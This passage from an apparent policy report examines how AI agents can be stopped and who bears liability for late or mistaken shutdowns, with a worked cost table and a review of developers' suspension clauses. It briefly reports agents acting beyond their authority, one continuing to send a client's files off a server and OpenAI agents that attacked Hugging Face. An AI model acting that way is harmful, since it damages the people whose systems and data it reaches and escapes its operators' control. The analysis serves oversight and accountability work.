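Perez's proposal works well on the developer and the host. Once the agent switches to the open-weight model, an American or German order has little effect unless Brazil cooperates. The measures for when a stop fails then matter most, and the French client's best option is probably to cancel the agent's login.

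In principle, AULA would work better after the switch, because the authority belongs to the agent whichever model it runs on. The French client could reject the agent without waiting for any government. But if the client doesn't check the registry, revocation changes only the agent's legal position, and the files keep leaving the server. A dishonest operator would also have no reason to revoke the authority, so the contract would need to give someone else that power.

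A law based on either proposal should therefore cover the services that agents use, such as the client's server, because those services can refuse an agent wherever its operator lives and whatever model it runs on.

### Liability for stopping too late

People harmed by an agent usually have no contract with the model's developer, so they must rely on general law. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, even if nobody could predict its exact form. On this view, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, and a company that can't stop its agent may be negligent before anything goes wrong.

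In *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on November 16, 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The case concerns OpenAI's own agents, including those that attacked Hugging Face, so even a win for the state would not settle who is liable when a customer's agent does the harm. Operators can't shift the blame to the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

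The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't negligent when a defective product injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data. A manufacturer that failed to supply a necessary safety update can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. A developer that knew how to correct a dangerous model but delayed could therefore face claims from consumers, though the directive doesn't cover a company's lost profits.

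Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether whoever deploys an agent should be liable even when not at fault. They warn that this strict liability could discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

### Liability for stopping by mistake

An unnecessary shutdown mostly harms operators. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause on who bears their losses, even if the government's order turns out to be wrong.

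When a developer stops a model depends partly on who bears the losses. Suppose a malicious post could cause $200 million of harm to outsiders. Stopping the model would prevent the harm but cost the developer $4 million and operators $15 million. If the chance of harm is 15 percent, the expected harm is $30 million, so stopping is worth the total cost of $19 million. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected harm is $10 million, so stopping costs more than it saves. The table shows what a developer would do if it considered only its own expected costs.

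| What the developer has to pay | 15 percent chance of harm | 5 percent chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm, none of the operators' losses | Stops | Stops unnecessarily |
| A tenth of the harm, none of the operators' losses | Keeps running, though it should stop | Keeps running |
| All the harm and all the operators' losses | Stops | Keeps running |

Making the developer pay for both leads to the right decision each time in this example, but only because the developer knows the odds. In a real incident it would have to guess, and it might wait for better evidence because stopping the model would certainly mean paying operators. As a compromise, the law could protect developers that stop a model in good faith but make them pay operators if they had no reasonable grounds. A narrower restriction also helps because it reduces operators' losses.

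It can also be hard to prove who caused a wrongful stop. Perez cites a 1997 Maryland case in which the court would not infer from an escalator accident that a department store was negligent. When anybody present can press an escalator's stop button, it may be impossible to tell who did. A developer that lets many employees suspend a model should therefore record who gave each order and why.

### What developers' contracts provide

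Standard contracts place most of the loss on operators. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer that broke its rules, or any customer if there was a risk to the service or the law prohibited supplying it. Anthropic would try to give notice and restore access, but accepted no liability for losses from the suspension, including lost profits. OpenAI's consumer terms from the same year limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

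Suppose the lamp shop pays $100 a month for a model and loses $500 in profit each day without it. An 18-day suspension, as long as Fable 5's, would cost the shop $9,000. The shop would recover nothing under a clause like Anthropic's. If the clause instead capped damages at twelve months' payments, the shop would recover at most $1,200, and only if it could show that the developer was liable. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce such clauses in certain cases, especially against consumers, but a small business would rarely find it worthwhile to sue over $9,000.

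Large customers can negotiate for service credits, longer notice or a higher limit. They should check whether these terms still apply when a government orders the shutdown, since many contracts excuse a company from obligations the law forbids it to perform. An operator that sells agents to its own customers needs a matching clause in its contracts with them. Otherwise it may have to compensate its customers for an outage while the developer owes it nothing.
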